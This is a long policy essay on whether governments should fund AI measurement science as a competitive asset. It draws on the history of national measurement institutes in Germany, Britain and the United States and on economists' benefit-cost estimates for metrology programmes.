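# Public investment in AI measurement science as an instrument of national policy

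## What AI measurement science is and why states pay for it

AI measurement science is the study of methods for assessing the properties and effects of artificial intelligence systems. Researchers design tests for AI models, work out how much to trust a score, and try to establish whether a laboratory result predicts anything about the same system in a hospital or an office. Companies and universities do much of this work. Governments pay for some of it, and some officials and policy analysts now defend the spending as a way for one country to get ahead of others. They cite as a precedent the national measurement institute, a state laboratory that keeps a country's reference standards and calibrates other standards against them. Industrial countries began to found such laboratories in the 1880s.

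### The chain behind a fuel pump

Metrology is the science of measurement, including units, calibration and the estimation of error. Drivers rely on it when they pay for ten gallons of petrol, because they cannot check the volume themselves. In the nineteenth-century United States, buyers could not be sure which gallon a seller meant. At least eight definitions existed before 1901, according to *How Do You Measure Fuel at the Gas Pump?* by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a gallon of wine might differ from a gallon of ale. NIST, the US national measurement institute, was founded in 1901 and now defines the gallon as 231 cubic inches for all liquids.

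Calibration links that definition to the pump at the filling station. Calibrating an instrument roughly means comparing it with a better one. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the field's international vocabulary, divides calibration into two steps. The laboratory first establishes how the instrument's readings relate to the values of a measurement standard, including the uncertainty in both. It then uses that relation to convert later readings into measurement results.

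For fuel, the sequence starts at the national institute, which measures the volume of containers holding from one to 500 gallons for state officials, according to NIST's *Fair Fuel Transactions*. State metrologists use their own laboratory standards to calibrate provers, the five-gallon vessels that inspectors take to filling stations. Typically at least once a year, an inspector pumps five gallons into a prover and compares the volume with the pump's display. NIST's *Everything you want to know about Commercial Retail Motor Fuel Dispensers* gives the permitted error as one cubic inch plus one more for each gallon. On the five-gallon test, a pump can therefore be off by six cubic inches in either direction, or about half of one per cent. A newly installed pump gets half that allowance.

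Metrologists call a reading with this kind of history traceable. JCGM's *metrological traceability* requires a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations, each contributing to the measurement uncertainty" that connects the result to a reference. Measurement uncertainty is the stated range within which the metrologist expects the true value to lie. The uncertainty added by each calibration matters because nobody could enforce a limit of six cubic inches with a prover whose own volume was uncertain by ten. In a note to the definition, JCGM warns that a traceable result may still be too uncertain for its purpose or contain mistakes.

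Besides physical references, inspectors need a documentary standard, which is a written, agreed specification or test method. For US fuel pumps this is NIST Handbook 44, which covers the design of the pump and the error an inspector may accept. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) recommends standards that describe how a product must perform over those that prescribe its design. For example, if a rule sets the pressure a water pipe must withstand instead of requiring copper of a given gauge, the manufacturer can choose the material.

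Conformity assessment is the checking, by test, inspection or certification, that a product meets a standard. Most US states require an evaluation of each fuel pump design before anyone may sell it, and inspectors then check individual pumps. In accreditation, an independent body attests that a laboratory or certifier is competent to carry out specific tasks. NIST's *Laboratory Metrology* describes how NIST gives state laboratories proficiency tests, evaluates the participating laboratories every year, and pays part of the fees of those that go on to full accreditation. The states, not NIST, regulate filling stations, using NIST's training, handbooks and reference values.

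Even when its readings are fully traceable, a fuel pump measures volume, but drivers buy fuel for its energy. Petrol expands as it warms, so a warm gallon contains less energy than a cool one, although underground tanks limit the difference by keeping the fuel near a reference temperature of 60°F. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality that its users take it to measure.

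### Tests of AI systems

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that lets users compare different models' scores. Public bodies and private companies produce both. In July 2026, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme to grade models in selected areas with exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). In October, the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark intended to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

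Scale's partner was the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. During the CAISI period, its staff members Keller, Steed and Bergman defined AI measurement science in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* as "the scientific study of methods used to assess AI systems' properties and impacts".

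Keller and colleagues list open research questions in much the same terms as those used for the fuel pump. One is whether a high score on a set of mathematics problems shows mathematical reasoning or only accuracy on problems of that sort. Another is how uncertain the score is, and some published results omit error bars. A third is what to compare the score with, because a diagnostic tool's score means little without the accuracy of expert physicians beside it. They also ask how well tests before release predict what a system does afterwards. It is still unclear how far today's AI evaluations qualify as measurements in the metrologist's sense.

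Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings. Engineers know in general how a large language model operates but often cannot say why it gave a particular answer. A model's internal states might serve as an additional measuring instrument. Keller and colleagues ask when hidden activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes between input and output, allow more reliable measurements than the outputs alone.

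### Why markets underprovide shared measurement

The economic case for public metrology starts from the fact that a new test method is expensive to develop but costs almost nothing to share with another user. This is the basis of the main argument in *The Economics of Metrology and Measurement* (Swann, 2009), a study for the British government's National Measurement Office. Suppose, with invented figures, that a method costs £10 million to develop and would be worth £1 million to each of fifty firms. Together the firms would gain £50 million, but none of them would spend £10 million to get £1 million back. More generally, a worthwhile project gets no private funding when its fixed cost is higher than the benefit to any single user but lower than the total benefit to all users.

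The fifty firms could form a club and share the cost. Firms sometimes do, but Swann points out that the beneficiaries are often too scattered and too different to organise. Each also has a reason to wait for the others to pay. *The economics of metrology* (Robertson and Swanepoel, 2015), a review for the Australian government, traces this to the two properties of a public good. A measurement standard is non-rival, since one firm's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, since it is practically impossible to stop anyone from using it once it exists. A firm that pays for a standard therefore equips its competitors, who free ride. Excluding them would be a poor remedy even where feasible, because turning away users who cost nothing to serve wastes part of the benefit. Test methods and reference data that a whole industry shares in this way are called infratechnology, a term from the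 economist Gregory Tassey.

Swann gives reasons besides cost for public support. A measurement system becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it, so the state has reason to spread it widely. Access also has to stay open, since a supplier whose product does badly on some characteristic may prefer that nobody else can measure it. Impartiality is an old concern too, because a merchant who defined the pound would have a financial interest in how much it weighed. A similar conflict of interest could arise in AI, where developers report results for their own models. Keller and colleagues observe that performance reports, from developers and researchers alike, often lack the details readers need to judge them.

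Swann finds the case for public funding strongest for metrology research, weaker for building measuring tools, and almost nonexistent for routine use, where costs are low and the user keeps most of the benefit. By that reasoning, a bank that tests a chatbot on its own customers' questions needs no subsidy, but research into how to test chatbots in general might well deserve one.

Unlike the gallon, which people can use indefinitely, a published benchmark may lose its value, because developers can train models on its items, deliberately or by accident, and the scores then overstate the models' ability. Keller and colleagues list the overlap between training data and test items as an open problem, and ask how releasing a benchmark publicly affects later testing. Knowledge of how to build a good test looks like a full public good, but the test items are only partly one, which is consistent with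 NIST's reliance on exclusive data.

*Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, applies the same economic reasoning to AI research as a whole and gives interpretability as an example of work with wide benefits but little short-term return to any one company. It compares roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research and development in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024. Those totals cover all of AI and include commercial investment, so they are of little use for estimating the shortfall in measurement funding.

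### Measurement as competitive infrastructure

The public-good argument for funding metrology does not depend on rivalry between countries, so it would apply to a world government as much as to the US Congress. Those who defend AI measurement as a national asset add the idea of competitive infrastructure, meaning a shared facility that a state funds because it expects an advantage over other states.

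The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) is the leading official statement of this outlook. It describes a race for global dominance and predicts that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. The plan supports measurement partly as a way to speed adoption. The White House considers large organisations' slow uptake of AI a greater bottleneck than the technology itself, and blames distrust and a lack of clear standards, among other things. It therefore wants NIST to lead efforts in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture to develop national standards and measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks.

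Defence is another reason for states to fund AI measurement science. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available as an unofficial copy in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, describes unpredictable behaviour as an obstacle to using AI where lives are at stake. It proposes a programme on interpretability and related problems under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. CAISI would also lead tests of advanced models for weapons and cyber risks, and of adversaries' systems for backdoors. The United States would export standards along with its chips and models, so that allies do not come to depend on a rival's technology.

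As an argument for funding measurement, this has a gap. In the sentence about global standards, influence over standards follows from the size of the ecosystem. For public measurement to be a source of advantage, better tests would also have to speed adoption, and adoption would have to enlarge the ecosystem. That is plausible, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

The properties that justify public funding also make it hard to keep the benefit at home. If nobody can be kept from using a measurement standard, foreign firms can use it too. The official summary of *America's AI Action Plan* includes the aim of stopping adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment", but economists expect free riding with a public good. A government could keep its methods secret or charge for them, but it would then lose some of the wide use that makes the infrastructure valuable.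 Robertson and Swanepoel give one reason for a country to have its own institute anyway, which is that firms relying on foreign measurement bodies are exposed to competitors who could exploit prices or delay access. This is an argument against dependence, but it does not show that a national institute puts its country ahead.

The competitive case thus combines four claims, and each needs separate evidence:

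1. Shared measurement of AI raises productivity.
2. It needs public money, because private firms would supply too little.
3. Enough of the gain stays at home to give the paying country a relative advantage.
4. It strengthens national security.

Robertson and Swanepoel report returns of many times the cost for a group of US studies. A programme with such a return could still leave the country no better placed against rivals that obtained the same methods free, so assessing relative advantage requires comparing gains at home and abroad. A high return also does not show that public money was needed. Companies finance some metrology projects themselves, so the programme's results should be compared with what companies would have done without the state.

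The security value of AI measurement depends largely on whether anyone acts on the results. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* credits CAISI with several published evaluations, including one of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, but finds no public record yet of how agencies use them in procurement or in protecting critical infrastructure.

An appeal to security can also change how a government handles the work. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the classic account of this process, called securitization, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker presents an issue as an existential threat to something the audience values, and the audience accepts that the threat justifies measures outside the normal rules of politics, such as secrecy. If the audience doesn't accept this, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move". An issue can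 be securitized whether or not the threat is real.

Strong language about security is therefore not enough to meet the definition. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls the opacity of AI models "a serious national security risk", but it does so to support research funding, which is an ordinary budget request. Restrictions on publication would come closer to the definition. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the US centre's staff were reporting to the White House and that the centre had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Whatever the reason, other laboratories and companies cannot build on unpublished findings, so any gain in security may reduce productivity.

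The evidence on productivity comes mainly from economic studies of the national measurement institutes and from US government tests of search engines and face recognition, which are closer to AI. The founding of the German, British and US institutes, the present US and British AI programmes, and the proposals to fund interpretability all help to show whether public money is needed. The evidence on relative advantage comes from the European Union and China, which tie AI measurement to law and planning, and from international arrangements going back to the Metre Convention of 1875, under which countries share what they might have kept to themselves. The security claim has to be judged against the political and security pressure on the US standards bureau, in disputes from battery additives to encryption, and the classified testing of frontier AI models in the United States since June 2026.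 Doubts about the validity of AI evaluations weaken all four claims, because a test that measures the wrong thing can't raise productivity or protect anyone.

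## The first national measurement institutes in Germany, Britain and the United States

The Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt (PTR), or Imperial Physical-Technical Institute, began work in Charlottenburg, on the edge of Berlin, in October 1887. Kind (2014), in *Der Genius Loci*, calls it the world's first national metrology institute. Its founders argued that private firms would not pay for measurement research, and that Germany would gain on its rivals by paying for it. Within fourteen years Britain and the United States had institutes of their own, and campaigners there pointed to Germany's industrial success. How much the PTR contributed to that success is less clear, because German industry was already growing fast when the institute opened.

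### From a museum of instruments to an imperial institute

The first proposal for what became Germany's Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt (PTR) was for a museum. In 1872 the mathematician Karl-Heinrich Schellbach, advised by the physicist Hermann Helmholtz and the astronomer Wilhelm Foerster, among others, asked the Prussian crown prince for a public collection of scientific instruments and machine tools that instrument makers could copy. The Prussian Academy of Sciences rejected the plan, according to the anniversary history from the PTR's successor, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB, 2012). Foerster then sent much the same text to the state's surveyors, with less about culture and more about map-making. The revised text won over Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, but the Prussian parliament put off the funding decision for years.

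By 1883 the electrical manufacturer Werner Siemens was leading the campaign. That June, Siemens, Helmholtz, Foerster and others argued in a memorandum to the Prussian government that precision technology faced problems that no private firm could profitably tackle, because the work was difficult and expensive and promised no immediate return. Swann made essentially the same argument for the British government in 2009. Siemens added in his own statement that no country's industry could win and keep a leading international position unless the country also led in science.

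Prussia still hesitated, so in March 1884 Siemens turned to the German Empire and gave more emphasis to national rivalry. He wrote that in the competition between peoples, the country that is first to enter new paths and build industries on them has a decided advantage. He offered half a million marks in land or money. The deed he signed in November 1885 gave the Empire 19,800 square metres of land in Charlottenburg, on condition that it paid for the buildings, equipment and upkeep.

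The industries that stood to benefit were divided. In an account published by PTB (2008), Rudolf Huebener and Heinz Lübbig describe how the Association of German Engineers complained that the institute would mainly serve Siemens's own interests and that its technical staff would study the wrong problems. The German Society for Mechanics and Optics sent similar doubts to Chancellor Bismarck, who withheld the money for a time. The parliamentary finance committee then approved 160,000 marks for the technical division and nothing for physical research, which had the least obvious commercial use. The Reichstag, the imperial parliament, did not fund both until March 1887, when its newly elected members voted about 700,000 marks. Huebener and Lübbig consider the argument about international competition in advanced technology especially helpful in winning that vote, and so in securing money for physical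 research.

Henry Carhart, an American physicist who had worked at the PTR as a guest in 1899, reports in *The imperial physico-technical institution in Charlottenburg* (1900) that the first grant was 868,251 marks over three years. By his figures, the land, buildings and equipment eventually cost about four million marks, an eighth of which came from Siemens's gift.

Helmholtz became the first president in 1888, and critics accused Siemens of tailoring the institute to his friend. A board of 24 representatives of government, science and industry reviewed the president's annual report, advised on the budget and approved appointments. Kind, drawing on the German edition of David Cahan's *An institute for an empire* (1989), believes the PTR's main laboratory was the first building anywhere designed for precision measurement. It stood on two metres of concrete to reduce vibration, and the best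 measuring rooms were in the windowless centre, where the temperature hardly changed.

The founders divided the institute into a physical division, which carried out research that needed more time and equipment than a university could usually provide, and a technical division, which adapted the results for industry and tested instruments. This arrangement worked badly in the long run. The rising number of tests left the physicists little time for fundamental questions, and each division ended up with its own laboratories for electricity, heat and optics. The technical director warned that he could not keep good staff if they did nothing but test. In 1914 Emil Warburg, the third president, replaced the two divisions with departments for optics, electricity and heat, each with a research section and a testing section.

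### The ohm and the testing service

German manufacturers previously had no official body to test and certify their products, according to *Die Physikalisch=Technische Reichsanstalt*, a description from about 1905. The existing imperial commission dealt with weights and measures and lacked the means for electrical work. This mattered especially to electrical firms, because buyers and sellers who used different units could not agree on how a cable or lamp performed.

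Electrical resistance had two rival units. In 1860 Siemens proposed the resistance of a column of mercury one metre long and one square millimetre in cross-section, which a well-equipped laboratory could reproduce for itself. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science preferred a unit derived from length, mass and time, and distributed it as wire coils. In 1881 an international congress in Paris kept the British definition of the ohm but chose a mercury column to embody it, leaving the column's exact length to further measurement.

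The PTR was founded six years after the main compromise, but it took part in what followed. In 1892 the British Association's committee formally adopted the mercury standard, with Helmholtz and physicists from France and the United States as members. The next year Helmholtz travelled to Chicago for the congress that was to fix the ohm, the ampere and the volt. The PTR added a practical way of getting the agreed ohm into factories.

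The PTR's physicists began by measuring the bore of glass tubes to determine the dimensions of the mercury inside. Early each year, they compared this mercury standard of resistance with coils of manganin, an alloy whose resistance barely changes with temperature. Coils are much easier to handle than mercury, so the technical division could keep its own set and compare customers' apparatus with it. In 1899, Carhart reports, the division calibrated 33 resistance boxes and similar devices containing 1,153 separate resistors. It also checked 133 standard cells, which are batteries that supply a known voltage. Current can be calculated from voltage and resistance using Ohm's law, so the two kinds of standard were enough to cover all three quantities. An 1898 law required the PTR to maintain the electrical units and test electrical instruments.

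The PTR calibrated more thermometers than any other instrument. It calibrated 18,777 in 1899, and a station under its control in the town of Ilmenau had tested about 350,000 in ten years. Instrument makers could also pay to engrave master scales on the institute's machine for dividing circles, which they then copied in production. The institute's research sometimes helped industry directly. In 1900, for example, the PTR physicist Ernst Gumlich found that iron containing silicon loses less energy to stray electric currents, and makers of electrical machinery quickly adopted his discovery.

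The PTR's customers paid about a quarter of what a calibration cost. Fees brought in some 40,000 marks a year, against spending of about 334,000. According to Carhart, the German government thought the subsidy worthwhile because it brought German instrument makers more foreign orders. The PTR also opened its services to foreign institutions of learning, so German taxpayers subsidized calibrations for rival countries too.

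Private donors gave the PTR far less than the state did. In 1912 firms and individuals set up a research fund for the institute with a capital of 260,000 marks, which earned 10,000 marks a year, and the electrical company AEG followed with an endowment of 100,000 marks. The institute's annual budget was by then around 500,000 marks. This is only weak evidence for the founders' claim that industry would not pay for measurement on its own, since firms had little reason to give more while the government was already paying.

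### From street lamps to Planck's law

The PTR's most famous result came from a request by the gas industry. In 1888, the German association of gas and water engineers prompted the institute to work on a dependable standard of brightness and better instruments for comparing lamps. Berlin was then deciding whether gas or electricity was the more economical way to light its streets. The PTR's first standard was the Hefner lamp, which burned amyl acetate and had an uncertainty of 1.5 per cent.

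A more fundamental standard would be a black body, an object that absorbs all the radiation that reaches it. Gustav Kirchhoff had shown in 1860 that its heat radiation depends only on temperature and wavelength, whatever its shape or material. No real surface is perfectly black, so in 1895 the PTR physicists Wilhelm Wien and Otto Lummer proposed using a heated hollow vessel with a small hole. A ray entering the hole bounces around inside until the walls absorb it. The hole therefore behaves almost exactly like a black body, and physicists can measure the radiation that comes out.

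Wien published a formula for this radiation in 1896, and for a few years it seemed to be correct. Then Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim heated a cavity to about 1,600°C and found more and more disagreement at longer wavelengths. Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum confirmed the discrepancy at still longer wavelengths in 1900. On 7 October, Rubens told Max Planck, a theorist at the University of Berlin, who found a formula that fitted all the PTR's measurements the same day. In modern notation it is:

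L = (2hc² / λ⁵) × 1 / (e^(hc/λkT) − 1)

Here L is the radiation emitted at wavelength λ by a black body at absolute temperature T (per unit of area, solid angle and wavelength), c is the speed of light, and h and k are constants of nature. Wien's formula is the same without the "− 1". For visible orange light at 1,600°C, the exponential term is so large that subtracting one changes the result by about three parts in a million. At the same temperature, Planck's formula gives 38 per cent more radiation than Wien's at a wavelength of six micrometres, in the infrared, and nearly three times as much at 18 micrometres. Planck derived his formula by December, but only by assuming that energy comes in discrete amounts. Physicists usually date quantum theory from his lecture on the derivation that month.

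Such measurements were hardly needed to compare street lamps, since the two formulas give nearly the same results for visible light. Lummer and his colleagues could go further because the Reichstag had funded a physical division as well as a testing service. The black body was slow to become useful as a light standard, and the Hefner lamp remained the official German standard until 1941. The radiation laws were useful sooner for measuring temperatures up to 2,000°C without contact, and Carhart credits the PTR's high-temperature work with helping the porcelain industry. Planck's law gave Germany no lasting lead, because physicists everywhere could use it once he published it.

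### Britain and the United States follow

Britain had several public testing bodies before the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) was founded, including the Kew Observatory, which NPL took over. According to NPL's *Our History*, the laboratory dates from 1900 and its purpose was to test instruments and materials and to determine physical constants. In 1902 the future King George V described its aim as "to effect a union between science and commerce".

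Fear of falling behind was part of the case for national measurement institutes. *Measures for Progress*, Rexmond Cochrane's official history of NIST, cites Richard Glazebrook, NPL's first director, in describing the laboratory as an attempt to preserve Britain's supremacy in trade and manufacture. Carhart reports that the British consul-general in Frankfurt thought Britain was losing ground through conservatism and neglect of science, whereas German science had allied itself with industry.

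The United States started further behind. In the mid-1880s its Office of Weights and Measures consisted of Charles Peirce, the philosopher and scientist who ran it, and two assistants. Peirce told a congressional commission that the office was "a very slight affair", but he did not ask for much more and thought it unreasonable to expect original science from a government bureau. The commission also considered a plan from the National Academy of Sciences for a Department of Science with a physical laboratory, but shelved it. Opponents feared that such a department would compete with universities and eventually interfere in business.

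By 1900 the lack of standards was causing trouble. Electric light companies had agreed among themselves to sell a lamp as "2,000 candlepower" when it gave only 400 to 500 by British or German standards. Arthur Kennelly of Harvard told Congress that disputes over electrical measurement were causing frequent and expensive lawsuits. At a meeting of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers that September, Samuel Sheldon described two companies that made nearly identical products. Each company's products varied by little more than 0.1 per cent, but the two companies' products differed by about 2 per cent because their reference standards did not match.

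Americans who needed an authoritative calibration usually had to send their instruments to Europe. On Carhart's first day at the PTR, its staff asked him about a long correspondence with the Brooklyn Navy Yard, which wanted them to calibrate electric lamps for American warships. Carhart found it humiliating that a US government office had to rely on a foreign institute in an industry that had begun in America. The PTR used an American-made Weston instrument to measure current and voltage, but would not accept the manufacturer's calibration. Carl Hering, the president of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, visited the PTR in September 1900 and was amused that its staff called Edward Weston's standard cell the "cadmium cell", as if they disliked admitting that it came from America.

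Treasury Secretary Lyman Gage proposed a national bureau to Congress in April 1900. Samuel Stratton, a physicist from Chicago who later became its first director, drafted the bill and collected endorsements from scientific societies, railways and manufacturers. Gage noted that Germany spent $116,000 a year on its two measurement bureaus and Britain spent $62,100, while the American office received $10,000. His letter listed the needs of industry, science and the territories the United States had recently acquired. During the debate, one congressman read out a telegram from Hering that began "National humiliation not to have own standards".

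NIST's history shows that Congress worried more about the cost of a national standards bureau than about the principle. The Senate reduced the proposed staff from 21 to 13, and the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee opposed the bureau altogether. James Southard, who introduced the bill in the House, promised that fees would largely cover the bureau's costs, but they never did. Congress created the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) by an act of 3 March 1901. Its job was to keep and compare standards, test instruments, measure the properties of materials and solve any problem connected with standards. It had no power to enforce standards, but it still came under political pressure later.

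These arguments are mostly about dependence, delay and confusion at home. A US bureau could reduce all three without putting American industry ahead of Germany's. Americans could use the PTR cheaply, but shipping and customs made it slow, and as a foreign institute it had no authority to settle disputes between two American firms.

### What the PTR did for German industry

Cochrane's history of NIST gives the strongest version of the claim that the PTR made German industry successful. He writes that Germany worked with industry through the PTR and within a decade gained a world monopoly in aniline dyes, along with unrivalled porcelain, optical glass and precision instruments. Exports of instruments and optical glass tripled in that time. His source is Carhart, who was campaigning for an American copy of the PTR and so had a strong reason to praise the original.

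The dates do not fit well with the idea that the PTR created Germany's industrial strength. Siemens's company had completed a telegraph line from London to Calcutta around the end of the 1860s and exhibited the first electric railway in 1879. The glassworks at Jena, which supplied the optical industry, opened in 1884. In 1887 the British parliament required labels of origin on imported manufactures to discourage people from buying foreign goods, and so created the phrase "Made in Germany". German competition was evidently a concern before the PTR had tested anything. The PTR is even less likely to explain Germany's success in dyes, since Carhart's summary of the institute's chemical work in 1899 mentions salts, platinum and liquids for thermometers, but no dyes.

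Growth in the United States also suggests that an institute was not essential. American exports of manufactured goods nearly doubled in the decade before 1900, when the country had no national laboratory. The comparison is imperfect because American firms were using the PTR's services too, but it does show that an economy could grow quickly while relying on another country's standards.

Historians of the PTR tend to say that demand for the institute came from industry. Huebener and Lübbig, in PTB's account, attribute Germany's industrial expansion above all to rapid progress in science and technology, and say the electrical industry's need for reliable units was among the reasons for founding the PTR. According to PTB's longer history, Britain and the United States copied the institute because its benefits to German industry were obvious. That explains why they acted, but foreign observers'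 impressions don't show how large the benefits were.

The PTR probably helped industries that were already growing, instrument makers most of all. They competed on accuracy, which a PTR certificate helped them demonstrate to foreign buyers. Even for instrument makers, nobody can tell from the export figures how much of the growth would have happened without the PTR.

### Johannes Stark and the end of the board

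The PTR's standing depended on its scientists and on the board that approved their appointments. Planck, who sat on the board from 1908, insisted that the top posts go to the best man available. Albert Einstein, who had done experiments on magnetism at the institute, joined the board in 1916 and often intervened in discussions of the institute's research in his first years.

In April 1933, after the Nazis took power, the Interior Ministry removed Einstein from the board, saying that his attitude to Germany's "national renewal" made his membership impossible. The new president was Johannes Stark, a Nobel laureate in physics who had supported Hitler early on and attacked modern theoretical physics as Jewish. The board met for the last time that year. It was abolished at Stark's instigation at the beginning of 1935. Its powers passed to the president, in line with the Nazi leadership principle,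 leaving no independent body to examine his reports or refuse his appointments.

Kind describes Stark's presidency, which lasted until 1939, as a time of strong political influence but also of expansion. A growing budget therefore does not prove that a measurement institute is free of political control. The scientists who rebuilt the institute after the Second World War gave it a board again from the start. The board still advises on strategy and helps to choose the president, but it no longer approves appointments or proposes the budget.

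## How economists estimate the return on public measurement

German export figures could not show what the PTR was worth, because nobody knew how the instrument makers would have done without it. Economists who value today's measurement institutes have far more data than Carhart had, but every estimate still depends on what they assume firms would do if the institute did not exist. Published benefit-cost ratios for Britain and the United States range from about 2 to 249.

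### How measurement raises output

Measurement can make production more efficient, help new products succeed, cut the cost of doing business and make regulations cheaper to obey. Swann illustrates the effect on production with plasterboard. Workers used to test a board by taking it off near the end of a production line that can be 400 metres long. Sensors now measure the board within the first five or ten metres and adjust the process automatically, so a fault ruins less board.

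Measurement helps innovators because customers may not believe a new product is better until someone can test the claim. For much the same reason, it lowers transaction costs, which are the costs of finding, checking and agreeing on a purchase. For example, a builder who trusts the certificate on a fire-resistant board does not have to test the board.

More accurate measurement saves money on regulation by allowing smaller safety margins. Suppose a factory must keep its emissions below 100 units and its instrument may be wrong by up to 10. To be sure of obeying the law, the factory has to clean its emissions further whenever the reading reaches 90. With an instrument accurate to within 2 units, it can wait until 98 and avoid some unnecessary cleaning.

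Tassey, while a senior economist at NIST, identified three general uses for measurement methods: describing products, doing research, and controlling manufacturing. Swann tallied the outcomes of 29 NIST case studies and counted higher productivity and lower transaction costs 12 times each, more efficient research 11 times, and cheaper compliance with regulations twice.

Swann suggests that the returns to more accurate measurement follow an S-shaped curve in any one application. They are small until measurements become good enough to use, then rise quickly, then level off. A programme that is too small to reach the steep part of the curve may achieve almost nothing, and one that has passed it may need new applications to justify further spending.

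### The benefit-cost ratio

A benefit-cost ratio is a programme's total benefit divided by its total cost, after discounting both. Discounting reduces amounts that arrive later, because people prefer money now to the same sum in ten years. In symbols, with B and C for the benefit and cost in year t, and r for the discount rate:

benefit-cost ratio = Σ [B / (1 + r)ᵗ] ÷ Σ [C / (1 + r)ᵗ]

In an invented example, a government spends £10 million a year for five years on a new test method, and firms gain £15 million a year from year 3 to year 12. Before discounting, the benefits total £150 million and the costs £50 million, a ratio of 3. Discounted at the British Treasury's rate of 3.5 per cent, the benefits fall to £116 million and the costs to £45 million, a ratio of 2.6. US budget rules required a rate of 7 per cent for studies of a NIST programme that shared the cost of company research, according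 to NIST's *Toward a Standard Benefit-Cost Methodology for Publicly Funded Science and Technology Programs*. At that rate the ratio would be 2.2.

The result is much more sensitive to how much of the benefit would have come anyway, and to how much of it goes to other countries:

| What the government counts (3.5% discount rate) | Benefit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All the benefit | £116 million | 2.6 |
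| Only the half that would not have come anyway | £58 million | 1.3 |
| Only the 40% that stays at home | £47 million | 1.0 |
| Only the new benefit that stays at home | £23 million | 0.5 |

Every row describes the same programme. A finance minister who looked only at the last row would cancel it, although it would still create £58 million of new benefit worldwide at a cost of £45 million.

### NPL's model of its own value

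*The Economic Impact of the National Measurement System Programme* (Nayak, Dias and King, 2026) estimates the return on public spending on a group of British laboratories that includes the National Physical Laboratory, whose economists wrote the paper. The government spends about £100 million a year on the laboratories, up from about £80 million in the years covered by the model's data. The laboratories provide calibrations, help firms with innovation, do research and spread knowledge through training and guidance. The economists put a money value on only the calibrations and the help with innovation.

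Calibrations traceable to the laboratories reach more than 74,000 British businesses. To estimate the value of these calibrations, Nayak and colleagues adapted the Solow model, a standard account of how capital, labour and technology determine output. In their version, machines sometimes malfunction and engineers run tests to catch defective products. Imprecise instruments cause engineers to scrap more good products, which makes machinery less productive and reduces investment.

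The economists then suppose that the laboratories close. British firms could still send instruments abroad, for instance to the Dutch institute VSL, but the extra cost would lead about a third of those using precise calibrations to settle for basic ones. The model converts this into money in four steps:

1. The measurements that firms use to test products become about 1 per cent more variable.
2. The rate at which firms wrongly reject good products rises from 0.30 to 0.35 per cent.
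3. Testing is now less worthwhile, so firms do 1.1 per cent less of it. They save £317 million of the £28.8 billion they spend on it each year.
4. The economy uses 0.09 per cent less capital relative to labour, and annual output falls by £1.1 billion.

Subtracting the saving from the lost output leaves a net private loss of £783 million a year, or £9.79 for each pound of the £80 million budget. This is more than four-fifths of the programme's estimated private benefit, and it comes from a change that affects one good product in 2,000. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that this method is less tried and tested than the one they use for innovation. If a sixth of the firms switched to basic calibrations instead of a third, and the later effects shrank in proportion, the return would halve.

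For innovation, the economists count firms that used NPL's paid services or collaborated with it on research in at least five years out of six. There were 429 in 2023. An econometric study by the consultancy Belmana had found that such firms take on an average of 6.3 extra employees a year because of the support. The model treats these people as having moved from other jobs, so it counts only their pay rise of £4,080 a year, over six years that discounting reduces to 5.12:

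429 firms × 6.3 employees × £4,080 × 5.12 years ≈ £56 million

Nayak and colleagues double this to include profits and double it again for knowledge that spreads to other firms. They then subtract the £55 million that firms spend working with the laboratories, which leaves about £170 million, or £2.13 per pound of public money.

Firms choose to work with NPL, and those that do so for years are probably better run than most. *A Summary of the Evidence for the Economic Impact from the NMS* (Qureshi, Olokesusi and King, 2026) reports that about 5 per cent of all British businesses close each year, but only 0.6 per cent of the regularly supported ones do. In a control group of similar firms the rate is about 2 per cent, so most of the apparent advantage comes from the kind of firm that uses the laboratories. Matching firms on recorded characteristics only partly corrects for this self-selection,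 because it can't adjust for unrecorded qualities such as ambition. The definition of regular support also favours survivors, because a firm that closes in its first four years can never meet it.

Adding the two streams and subtracting the government's own pound gives an average social return of £10.91 for every pound of public money. This figure covers the whole programme, so it suits a decision about abolishing the laboratories. For a partial cut, Nayak and colleagues recommend the marginal return of £6.86. They obtain it by reducing the private return to 66 per cent of the average, mainly because a smaller cut would take about six years to work through the economy. The marginal figure therefore comes from adjusting for delay and depreciation, not from observing what happened when budgets changed.

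The same benefits produce very different headline numbers depending on which costs go into the denominator:

| Measure | Average | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit ÷ public and private costs (the benefit-cost ratio) | 2.94 | 2.22 |
| Net benefit ÷ government spending | 10.34 | 6.50 |
| Net benefit ÷ government spending, less rent that NPL pays back | 12.79 | 8.04 |

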